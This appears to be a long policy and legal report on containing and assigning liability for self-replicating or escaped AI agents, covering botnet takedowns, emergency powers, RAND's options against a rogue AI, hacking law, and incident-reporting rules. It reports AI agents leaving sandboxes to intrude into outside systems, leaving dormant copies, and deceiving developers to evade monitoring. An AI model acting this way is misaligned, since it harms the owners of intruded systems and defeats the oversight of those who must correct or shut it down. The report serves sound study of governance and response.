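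The machines that most need patching are often the hardest to patch. WannaCry hit computers whose owners had not installed an available update, and the manufacturers of the KV Botnet routers no longer issued updates for them. The cheap television boxes that worry Anthropic may never receive any. The realistic options for such devices are to disconnect them, replace them or ask internet providers to block the connections the AI uses to get in.

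#### Seizing servers

In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets, including Kimwolf, that together had infected at least three million devices. Investigators seized domain names and virtual servers registered in the United States, as Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) reports. The network company Lumen also discarded traffic meant for the botnets' control servers, according to The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets Behind Record 31.4 Tbps Global DDoS* (2026).

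This cut the operators off from devices that governments could not have visited one by one. But a television box that has lost its control server is still vulnerable. Kimwolf reached many of its victims through residential proxy networks, which route other people's traffic through household devices. These networks let it get past the home routers that normally shield such devices from the internet, and another intruder could use the same route.

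An operation against the Gootloader malware in November 2026 left a similar amount of work to do. American authorities removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers, but the malware had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, according to RTTNews' *Gootloader Malware That Infected Over 25000 Systems Worldwide Dismantled* (2026). Shadowserver worked with internet providers to identify and notify the victims.

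If a few powerful machines in an AI network ran the model for many weak ones, the powerful machines would be the obvious targets to seize. But they might belong to universities, hospitals or companies that were victims themselves, so a government would have to weigh the harm of taking them offline.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Governments can also act against a model's developer. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order that led it to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order barred only foreign nationals and did not require a general shutdown.

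Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the government had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

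Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the problem down, and the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge how serious it was. Two weeks later, the Commerce Secretary allowed a small group of American cybersecurity companies to use Mythos 5, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh. The department lifted the controls on both models by 30 June. The newspaper also reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners in June at the government's request. Officials could therefore restrict a model through informal pressure as well as a formal order.

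The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The rules treat sharing certain technology with a foreign national as an export, even if that person is in the United States, which helps explain how the order could cover Anthropic's own employees.

If a rogue agent depended on a hosted model, an order like this could stop it within hours, provided the company also stopped using the model internally. If the agent ran on a model with open weights, the government would face a legal obstacle as well as a practical one, because American export rules generally do not cover published software.

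### Emergency powers over networks and money

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the closest thing the United States has to a legal power to shut down the internet. It allows the president to close wire communication facilities, which might include internet cables and exchanges, or put them under government control. But the president must first proclaim that the country is at war or under threat of war. An AI that had escaped from an American laboratory would not clearly meet that condition, however much damage it did.

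The president has more freedom over radio, which would include mobile networks and Wi-Fi, because any proclaimed national emergency is enough to invoke these powers. The government must compensate owners whose facilities it takes over or closes. No president is known to have used the powers to shut down the internet, and the courts have not settled whether a law from 1934 allows this.

The main economic power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring an emergency, the president can freeze assets and ban transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. This could help if an agent rented servers from a foreign company or investigators traced its money to a foreign gang. But the threat must come largely from outside the United States, and the agent is not a foreign national whose property the government can freeze.

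The Act also exempts "informational materials", such as publications and films. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. The publisher of an open-weight model could argue that weights are informational materials too.

Even in an emergency, a US president could not seize data centres without a law that allowed it. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman had no power to take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Companies might still cooperate, and many would want to, but foreign companies and the owners of infected devices could refuse.

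British ministers have broader powers. Under the Communications Act 2003, they can order the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend or restrict a provider's network to protect public safety or national security. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 also lets them make emergency regulations when existing laws are insufficient. These regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them, and Parliament can reject them. The government did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

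Australia has a more specific power. If a serious cyber incident affects critical infrastructure and the operator is unwilling or unable to deal with it, the Home Affairs Minister can authorise the Australian Signals Directorate to intervene, provided the prime minister and the defence minister agree. The agency can then change data on the operator's computers or disconnect them. The power would not extend to television boxes in people's homes.

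### RAND's assessment of the extreme options

Governments might consider more drastic measures if an AI threatened human survival. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three that the United States might be able to carry out alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. He assumed that the AI posed an imminent and catastrophic threat and was already spreading across the world, or likely to. He did not consider local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre.

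#### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear weapon detonated high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But a building with metal walls and no windows can reduce the field tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection. Vermeer thinks it is impossible to know the effect on real equipment without setting off a weapon.

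One explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. By his estimate, it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the Earth's land. The attackers would also have to wait between explosions for the atmosphere to recover, and it is not known how long that would take.

Even a technically successful electromagnetic pulse attack could leave people worse off. It would probably cripple the power grids and communications they needed to fight the AI, while copies of the AI in shielded equipment or backups might survive. It would also look to other nuclear powers like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option.

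#### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would aim to stop copies from spreading and working together. One way would be to attack the system that networks use to exchange routes for traffic. If the largest international network companies all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up routes through smaller networks.

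Disabling the domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numbers computers use, looks easier but might disrupt people more than the AI. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system, and nine of those organisations are based in the United States. If the root servers were shut down, copies of their records elsewhere would keep much of the system working for about a day. Even after that, an AI could reach other computers using numbers it had stored.

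Responders could instead disconnect the internet exchange points and undersea cables that carry most traffic. The world has more than 1,000 active exchange points, which are buildings where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would remain.

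These methods would at best contain the AI. Responders would still have to find and remove the copies, and organise that work without the internet. This was a problem on a smaller scale in 1988, when the sites that disconnected themselves missed the instructions for removing the Morris worm. A modern shutdown would also interrupt payments, public safety services and the control systems of essential infrastructure.

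#### Using AI against AI

The third option is to release other software against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the AI needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would instead track down the rogue AI's copies and delete them. It could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on hijacked devices.

A hunter program capable of beating the rogue AI might need so much independence that people could lose control of it as well. Even simple software has caused this kind of trouble. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's patch. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks it was supposed to help, including those of Air Canada and the US Navy.

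#### The verdict

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread around the world. He rates AI tools as more promising than limiting the internet or setting off nuclear explosions, but calls them highly speculative. If governments used all three, he would have them try AI tools first, then limit the internet, and use nuclear explosions only as a last resort. He puts more weight on preventing such a crisis and on agreeing plans with other countries beforehand, so that they could act both locally and together.

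He describes the analysis as preliminary, and his pessimism is about an AI much more powerful than the agents in current tests. A replicator confined to cheap television boxes would not justify any of these measures. Their harms are also better established than their benefits, because the measures would disrupt power, communications and trade even if the AI survived.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes some steps between cleaning individual machines and accepting a catastrophe. The first are closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, followed by dividing networks and denying the AI computing power. Power grids would be shut down only to prevent something worse. For accidents, the paper recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. Operators could install these now, and the effects of a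 false alarm would be relatively easy to reverse.

He also warns against lifting such measures too early, because an AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices. Cutting the power stops a copy from running but does not erase its files. If the agent had set itself to launch when the computer starts, it could resume when power returned, so responders would have to check each machine before reconnecting it.

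## Who is legally responsible when no person gave the order?

A company whose AI agent breaks into someone else's computer by accident has probably not committed a computer crime in the United States, Britain or Australia. The main offences require a person who intended the intrusion or at least knew that it was unauthorised. Victims have a better chance of recovering their costs by suing for negligence, if they can find someone to sue. The AI itself cannot be a defendant because courts do not treat software as a legal person, and it owns nothing that a victim could claim.

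### The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Under its current text, available in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, a person commits a crime if he or she "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and thereby obtains information from it. Three further offences cover damage:

- knowingly sending out a program or command and intentionally damaging a computer as a result (up to ten years in prison for a first offence that does serious harm);
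- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly damaging it (up to five years on the same condition);
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss, even without recklessness (up to one year for a first offence).

Serious harm includes losses of $5,000, physical injury, a threat to public health, and damage to ten or more computers within a year. A self-replicating AI could reach ten computers quickly.

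Lack of authorisation is the easiest element to prove against a developer whose agent broke into a computer system. Neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia had given OpenAI permission to enter its systems. But Kerr, an American law professor, notes that most laws against unauthorised access require defendants to know their access is unauthorised, and OpenAI says it learned of both intrusions only afterwards.

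Permission can be harder to judge when a customer has sent the agent. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped on Amazon using passwords customers supplied. According to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), the court found that Amazon would probably succeed on some of its claims because the browser continued after Amazon expressly withdrew permission. The court ordered Perplexity to stop, but by July 2026 the order was on hold during an appeal. Perplexity knew what its browser was doing, so the case offers little guidance on an agent that surprises its developer.

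The Act defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs or systems. Merely reading or copying files may not qualify. In the Medicare case, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes an email in which OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal files and created "a small test file" on the server. Prosecutors would struggle to argue that this was damage. They would have a much stronger case if an AI used so much of a machine's memory that the owner's programs stopped working.

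The difficult element is intentional access. In the 1986 Act, Congress wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. In the tests that led to intrusions into three organisations, Anthropic's staff had told the models they had no internet access. If the staff only misconfigured the tests, as the company says, Anthropic was careless in the way Congress wanted to exclude.

### What the Morris case decided

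The leading case on self-spreading software is *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction of Robert Tappan Morris, the student who released the 1988 worm. Morris argued that he had not meant to stop anyone from using their computers. He had designed the worm to use little computing time, and let it reinfect some machines only because he feared that administrators would block it by making their machines look already infected. He badly underestimated how often it would reinfect them.

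The court ruled that the government had to prove only that Morris had meant to enter the computers without permission, because "intentionally" applied to the access and not to the damage. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine. Kerr cites a 1996 case in which another appeals court rejected a similar argument about a later version of the Act.

A person who tells an agent to spread through other people's computers is in much the same legal position as Morris. That person could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent chose the victims, since Morris did not choose his individually either. It would also be no defense that the agent spread faster than expected.

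The comparison with Morris is weaker for a developer that did not intend any outside access. Morris wrote code to guess strangers' passwords, whereas OpenAI told its agents to exploit software flaws in a test it meant to keep inside a sandbox. Permission depends on whose computer it is, so a company that orders an attack on its own test machines has not intended unauthorised access. That remains true even if a prosecutor argues that OpenAI intended hacking and was mistaken only about where it would happen.

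### Recklessness after earlier warnings

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that the offence of reckless damage could cover the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and left the sandbox with one outside connection, through third-party software. The lawyers consider it plausible that running a capable hacking model under these conditions was reckless.

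That may well describe how the company ran the test, but recklessness satisfies only the damage element. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *15.28 Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, the government must also prove intentional access without authorisation. Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2021 case in which a court allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that unintentionally caused damage. But Porsche meant to send the update, so the case resembles Morris's more than OpenAI's.

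Prosecutors might instead rely on wilful blindness. Under a 2011 Supreme Court decision, people can count as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A laboratory whose agents had already escaped twice, and whose managers then told staff not to check the logs, would be at serious legal risk. Alston & Bird's lawyers think that ignored warnings, disabled safeguards and excessive permissions could all count against a company. But the Supreme Court distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness and negligence, so failing to look hard enough would not be enough to establish knowledge.

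The order of events therefore affects what OpenAI could have foreseen. Its agent entered the Medicare portal in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, so the company could not have learned from that attack in time. Every laboratory running tests since then has had notice of the risk. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) says the next organisation in OpenAI's position may for this reason find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen the consequences.

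Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessment before they weaken any safeguard. The record could help a company that took sensible precautions, but it could also show that staff knew the danger and went ahead.

#### Whose intent counts as the company's

American companies can be guilty of crimes that employees commit in the course of their work. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, quotes an appeals court as saying that this guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". Prosecutors would therefore have to show that a particular engineer or manager intended the intrusion. They could not prove intent by combining one employee's knowledge of a flaw with another's decision to run the test.

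An AI agent is not an employee, and courts have not treated a model's goals as criminal intent. The Mondaq article adds that nobody can reliably discover an AI's "intent", because its decision-making is mostly opaque. The 2026 transcripts weaken this objection a little, since METR could use OpenAI's records to infer what the agents at Hugging Face were trying to do. But even a transcript of an agent planning a break-in would not prove that anyone at the company wanted one.

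### The possible defendants

The customer who instructs an agent may be a more obvious defendant than its developer. If a customer tells an agent to steal files from a competitor, Alston & Bird's lawyers expect courts to treat the agent as a tool and the customer as the hacker. Responsibility is harder to assign when the instruction is vague, because a customer who asks an agent to "find out what our competitor charges" probably expects it to read a website. That excuse would be weaker if the customer had already watched the same agent break into websites to answer such questions and then asked again.

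Someone who publishes an open-weight model has not accessed a victim's computer. To convict that person of helping a hacker, prosecutors would generally have to show that they intended to help with the crime, and knowing that some unidentified user might misuse the model would rarely be enough. Someone who removed a model's safeguards, instructed it to survive and started it on a rented server would be far easier to prosecute, if investigators could identify them.

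Some cases may have no defendant. The person who started the first copy may be unknown or dead, or investigators may find only hijacked machines whose owners are victims too. The water utility would then have to pay for its own recovery or claim on its insurance.

The intent requirement can also, perversely, expose private responders to criminal liability. A security company that entered strangers' computers to delete copies of the AI would plainly intend the access, so it might commit a crime even if the laboratory that lost the AI had not. Mishcon de Reya warns that hacking laws may not distinguish defensive from offensive access. The American Act exempts lawfully authorised police and intelligence work, but not work by volunteers.

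### Suing for negligence

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue, but only over a violation of the Act, so they face the same problem with intent. They must sue within two years and usually have to show at least $5,000 in losses or one of a few other serious harms. The Act also does not allow claims for negligent software design. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims could sue under the Act on a theory of recklessness or foreseeability, but this would work only if the victims could also prove intentional access.

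Negligence law, which in the United States is mostly state law, does not require anyone to have intended the intrusion. The water utility would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused its losses. Negligence claims are meant for mistakes like leaving a hacking test connected to the internet.

Winning would still be difficult. Many American states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and a utility that spent a million dollars rebuilding its servers might have suffered no physical damage. The developer could also blame the utility for ignoring a software update. If the model was open-weight, the developer could argue that whoever modified and released it caused the harm.

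#### California's rule on autonomous AI

A developer might also argue that the AI acted by itself. California has barred this defence in civil cases since 1 January 2026. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not plead that it "autonomously caused the harm".

The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents the law as a way of ensuring accountability. The law prevents a company from arguing "the agent did it, so we are not responsible", but does not make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or point to somebody else's fault. For example, a company could argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the agent to act as it did. The law does not affect criminal cases. It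 also might not cover a website that only hosted somebody else's weights, since the website had not obviously developed, modified or used the AI.

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive goes further for consumers by making manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, without proof of negligence. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A householder could use it if defective AI software destroyed personal files, but a water utility could not, because only individuals can claim. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity.

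#### "If your product does that, you are responsible"

Jay Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, discussed AI that hacks websites in a television interview on 17 October 2026. He also said Americans wanted to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk. He named no law that makes a developer responsible, and as Director of National Intelligence he cannot prosecute anyone.

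In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Attorney General to prioritise hacking cases in which people use AI, but a president cannot remove the intent requirement from an act of Congress. The Federal Trade Commission might do more, because its power over unfair business practices does not depend on intent, although this power mainly protects consumers. In most accidental intrusions, state negligence law would give Clayton's statement its force, and a victim rather than the government would have to sue.

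Congress could change this. The Mondaq article suggests making negligence enough to convict for some offences, or extending a rule from food and drug law under which executives can be guilty of minor crimes they did not know about. Either change would make it easier to convict a careless laboratory, but could also put an ordinary business at risk of conviction if an AI agent it had bought did something unexpected.

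### Britain and Australia

British and Australian law have the same basic difficulty. Both countries have offences that cover reckless harm to computers, but a defendant must still know that the act or the change to the data is unauthorised.

| Offence | What the defendant must intend or know | Mental element for the harm |
|---|---|---|
| US: reckless damage | Intends the access, without authorisation | Recklessness |
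| UK, section 1: unauthorised access | Intends to gain access and knows it is unauthorised | None, because no harm is necessary |
| UK, section 3: impairing a computer | Knows the act is unauthorised | Intention or recklessness |
| UK, section 3ZA: causing or risking serious damage | Knows the act is unauthorised | Intention or recklessness |
| Australia, section 478.1: access to restricted data | Intends to cause the access and knows it is unauthorised | None, because no harm is necessary |
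| Australia, section 477.2: changing data so as to impair it | Knows the change is unauthorised | Recklessness |

The law firm Mishcon de Reya says Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may not cover a person who negligently or recklessly releases a system capable of serious harm. The Act's two offences involving recklessness only partly fill this gap. They could apply to someone who deliberately sent an agent into a hospital's network and did not care whether equipment failed, but they would be much harder to use against a laboratory that believed its agent was still in a sandbox.

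Under Australia's Criminal Code, prosecutors can also establish a company's intent by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, so they do not always have to find a guilty manager. A court might find such a culture at a laboratory whose staff routinely ignored escapes because investigating them would delay a new model. Courts have not yet tested how this would work when an AI carried out the act.

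#### Should the Medicare case have gone to the police?

In September 2026 Richard Marles, the Deputy Prime Minister, said the intrusion "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken", according to ITPro. The government's taskforce was to consider whether anyone had committed an offence. But a written briefing that Katy Gallagher's office circulated on 18 September described the incident as having no regulatory implications, according to Information Age.

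The federal police did not investigate because nobody made a formal report. HeadTopics says the agent accessed the data "without breaking any current law", but that is the article's wording, not a ruling by a court or prosecutor. In November, Bot Mutiny cited a Guardian report that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties. As of early December, no prosecutor in Australia or elsewhere appears to have charged OpenAI or Anthropic over the 2026 intrusions.

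A conviction looks unlikely on the public evidence, because nothing in it suggests that OpenAI's staff wanted the agent to break into the portal. Prosecution might discourage other companies from admitting to intrusions that nobody else had noticed.

Even so, there was a good case for referring the matter to the police, which would not have committed anyone to bringing charges. Much of what the government knew came from OpenAI, whose first assurance about credentials was wrong. Police could have sought evidence of what employees knew about the agent's earlier behaviour, although they might have needed American help. The decision not to prosecute would then have rested on an independent investigation.

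#### A "failure to prevent" offence

The government's rapid review recommended that officials consider a new offence for companies that develop a model which "engages in harmful conduct". According to Bot Mutiny, a company would be guilty if it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone intended the intrusion. Britain and Australia already have a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent bribery, with a defence for those that had adequate procedures.

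Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". It is unclear whether the offence would have covered the Medicare intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to work. A company offence would not by itself make those people liable.

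The proposal also leaves open-weight developers' responsibility uncertain. They could test a model before release and withhold it if it replicated too well, but they could not monitor or switch off copies after release. A court would have to decide whether careful testing was enough. If an unknown person had retrained the model to spread, it would also have to decide whether the original developer was still "responsible" for the version that did the harm.

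### When a state is responsible

A self-replicating AI would soon cross borders. If it damaged one country's hospitals or power stations, that country's government might demand compensation from another government. The usual starting point for such a claim is the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under these articles, a state is responsible if conduct that the law attributes to it breached an international obligation.

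The actions of a state's agencies count as the state's own, even when officials exceed their instructions. If the US Army released one of the self-replicating agents it wants and the agent spread beyond its target, the United States could hardly avoid responsibility by saying nobody had ordered the extra infections.

A private laboratory's conduct counts as the state's only in special circumstances, for example if the laboratory acted on the government's instructions or under its control, or if the government later adopted the conduct as its own. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the court did not hold the country responsible for their abuses because the United States lacked "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. An accident at a private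 laboratory in California or Shanghai would therefore not normally be attributable to the US or Chinese government, even if the laboratory had government contracts.

#### The disputed duty of due diligence

A state may still be legally responsible for failing to stop harm that came from its territory. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan consider this duty of due diligence binding in cyberspace. The United States and Britain have said they do not see enough state practice to establish such a rule. In 2015 a UN expert group that included both countries endorsed a similar principle, but only as a voluntary norm.

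Where the duty applies, a state must make a reasonable effort but does not have to succeed. Suppose Australia told Brazil that copies of an AI in a São Paulo data centre were attacking Australian hospitals. Brazil would have to use the means reasonably available to it, such as ordering the data centre to disconnect the machines. It would not have to find every infected television box in the country, and a poorer state with few specialists would be expected to do less. A state generally cannot use gaps in its own law as an excuse, so a foreign government might not accept the limits on American clean-up warrants as a reason for inaction.

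The duty less clearly covers an AI acting on nobody's orders, because the Corfu Channel rule concerns acts that would violate another state's rights, and software has no obligations under international law. The law on cross-border pollution is a closer fit. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, the tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that damaged farmland in the United States, although nobody had meant to harm the farms.

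#### What a victim state may do

The simplest lawful response is to ask the other state for help or for consent to remove the copies. If it refuses, the victim state can always take unfriendly but legal steps, such as expelling diplomats. Countermeasures are acts that would normally be illegal, such as disabling a server in the other country. A state may use them only to make another state stop or repair a wrong, and they must be proportionate and must not involve force.

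If an AI escaped by accident and its host state had no binding duty to act, no state would have committed a wrong that could justify countermeasures. The American and British position on due diligence protects both countries when copies run on their soil, but leaves them with fewer options when copies attack them from elsewhere. Self-defence would be even harder to justify, because it requires an armed attack, and lawyers already disagree about whether it covers attacks by groups that no state controls.

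A state can plead necessity even if no one has done anything wrong. It may breach an international obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, provided it does not seriously harm another state's essential interests. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker that had run aground outside British waters, to burn off its leaking oil, and no state protested. If an AI running in a foreign data centre were about to shut down a country's hospitals, deleting it remotely might also qualify. However, a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the danger, so a government whose agency had released the AI would probably need the consent of the country hosting the data centre.

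## What do incident-reporting rules cover, and what do they miss?

Reporting rules do not guarantee that a government would hear about a self-replicating AI while there were still few copies. Cyber rules require victims to report intrusions, but they mostly apply to organisations that run essential services. A householder with a copy on a TV box has no duty to tell anyone. AI rules require the developer to report, but California's, in force since January 2026, rarely require a report until someone has died or been injured.

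### What victims must report

The broadest American cyber-incident reporting rule is not yet in force. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 and left the details to CISA, which proposed a rule in April 2024 and sent a final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). A rule this costly normally takes effect no sooner than 60 days after publication, so this one could not bind anyone before January 2027.

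Until then, most American companies can choose whether to tell the federal government about an intrusion. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* mentions two exceptions. Cleared defence contractors must tell the Pentagon within 72 hours, and listed companies must publicly disclose an incident within four business days of deciding it is important to investors.

Under the proposed rule, an organisation would have to tell CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a "substantial" incident had occurred. An incident would be substantial if it caused a serious loss of data or service, threatened safety or disrupted operations. Some intrusions through a compromised supplier would also count. The rule would apply regardless of cause, so it would cover an intrusion by an AI agent that nobody had ordered to attack.

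CISA estimated that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Most are too large to count as small businesses, but the proposal also covers some smaller ones, including certain hospitals. Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) adds that CISA could issue subpoenas and that organisations would have to keep records of a reported incident for two years. Those records could help investigators trace an outbreak to its first copy.

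Even with the rule in force, the administrator at the water utility might not have to report the unfamiliar process on her server. It has read configuration files and opened connections but has not interrupted the water supply, so she would have to decide whether that access was a substantial loss of confidentiality. If the process had tried to break in and failed, she would not have to report it. The definition quoted in National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) covers only an event that "actually jeopardizes" a system or its information, whereas Directive 41 also covers imminent danger.

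| Cyber rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CIRCIA, as proposed | Larger organisations in 16 critical sectors, and some smaller ones | A substantial incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom | CISA |
| US: "major incident" duty | Federal agencies | Likely demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or the public, or a large breach of personal data | One hour to CISA; seven days to Congress | CISA and Congress |
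| EU: NIS2 directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors | Actual or possible severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | National cyber response team or regulator |
| UK: NIS Regulations 2018 | Operators of essential services and some digital companies | A significant effect on the service | 72 hours | The sector's regulator |
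| Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | Operators of critical infrastructure | A significant disruption, or a lesser effect that has happened or is likely | 12 hours for a significant disruption, otherwise 72 hours | Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) |

US agencies must report a "major incident" to Congress, but the test for one is almost the same as Directive 41's test for a "significant cyber incident", so the duty covers only incidents that are already very serious. The 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents filed would have fallen far short of that test.

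The other three laws differ most in how they treat harm that has not happened yet. Suppose a hospital finds a self-copying process that has taken up some memory but has not interrupted anyone's care. In the European Union, the hospital would probably have to report it, because NIS2 covers an incident that "is capable of causing" severe disruption. Australia's 72-hour duty extends to imminent incidents likely to affect a critical hospital. Under Britain's 2018 regulations, a hospital could go months without having to report the process, as long as its services continued. A bill that the British government introduced in November 2025 would cover incidents likely to have a significant effect and require a first notice within 24 hours.

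### What developers must report

The AI rules apply to companies that train very large models. They measure size by the number of calculations used in training.

| AI rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, the police or another suitable authority |
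| New York: RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Developers of similarly large models | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU: AI Act, with its code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

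#### California's four kinds of incident

The text of SB 53, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become reality;
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
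- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The law calls a risk catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. One of the three ways it lists for this to happen is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The law does not define loss of control. An escape is therefore reportable only if it injures someone, causes a catastrophe or involves certain kinds of deception.

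The bill's supporters had described a broader reporting requirement. A mid-2025 California Senate press release about an earlier version gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would report, with no mention of injury.

#### New York

New York's legislature also began with a broader rule. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 covered the "escape of the model weights" and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Such an event counted only if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be killed or injured. The final version largely follows California's definitions, though its reporting deadline is much shorter. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment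 report on implementing SB 53.

#### The European Union

The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, has the clearest definition of loss of control. It describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and names self-replication as one possible source. Stix and colleagues note that this wording does not require the loss to be irreversible. A company could therefore have experienced a loss of control even if it regained control of its agents after a day.

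But this definition concerns the risks that developers must assess. Separately, they must report serious incidents, which the Act defines by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not include cyber intrusions.

The code nevertheless gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model's "self-exfiltration", or removal of its own weights, so the drafters evidently expected such breaches to be reported. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could still argue that an intrusion was not a serious incident because it caused none of the Act's four results.

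The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was working on a question that required the real internet, so the exemption might not apply. A company has a stronger case for the exemption if it intended to keep the test inside a sandbox, although an escaped agent may do just as much harm to the people whose systems it enters.

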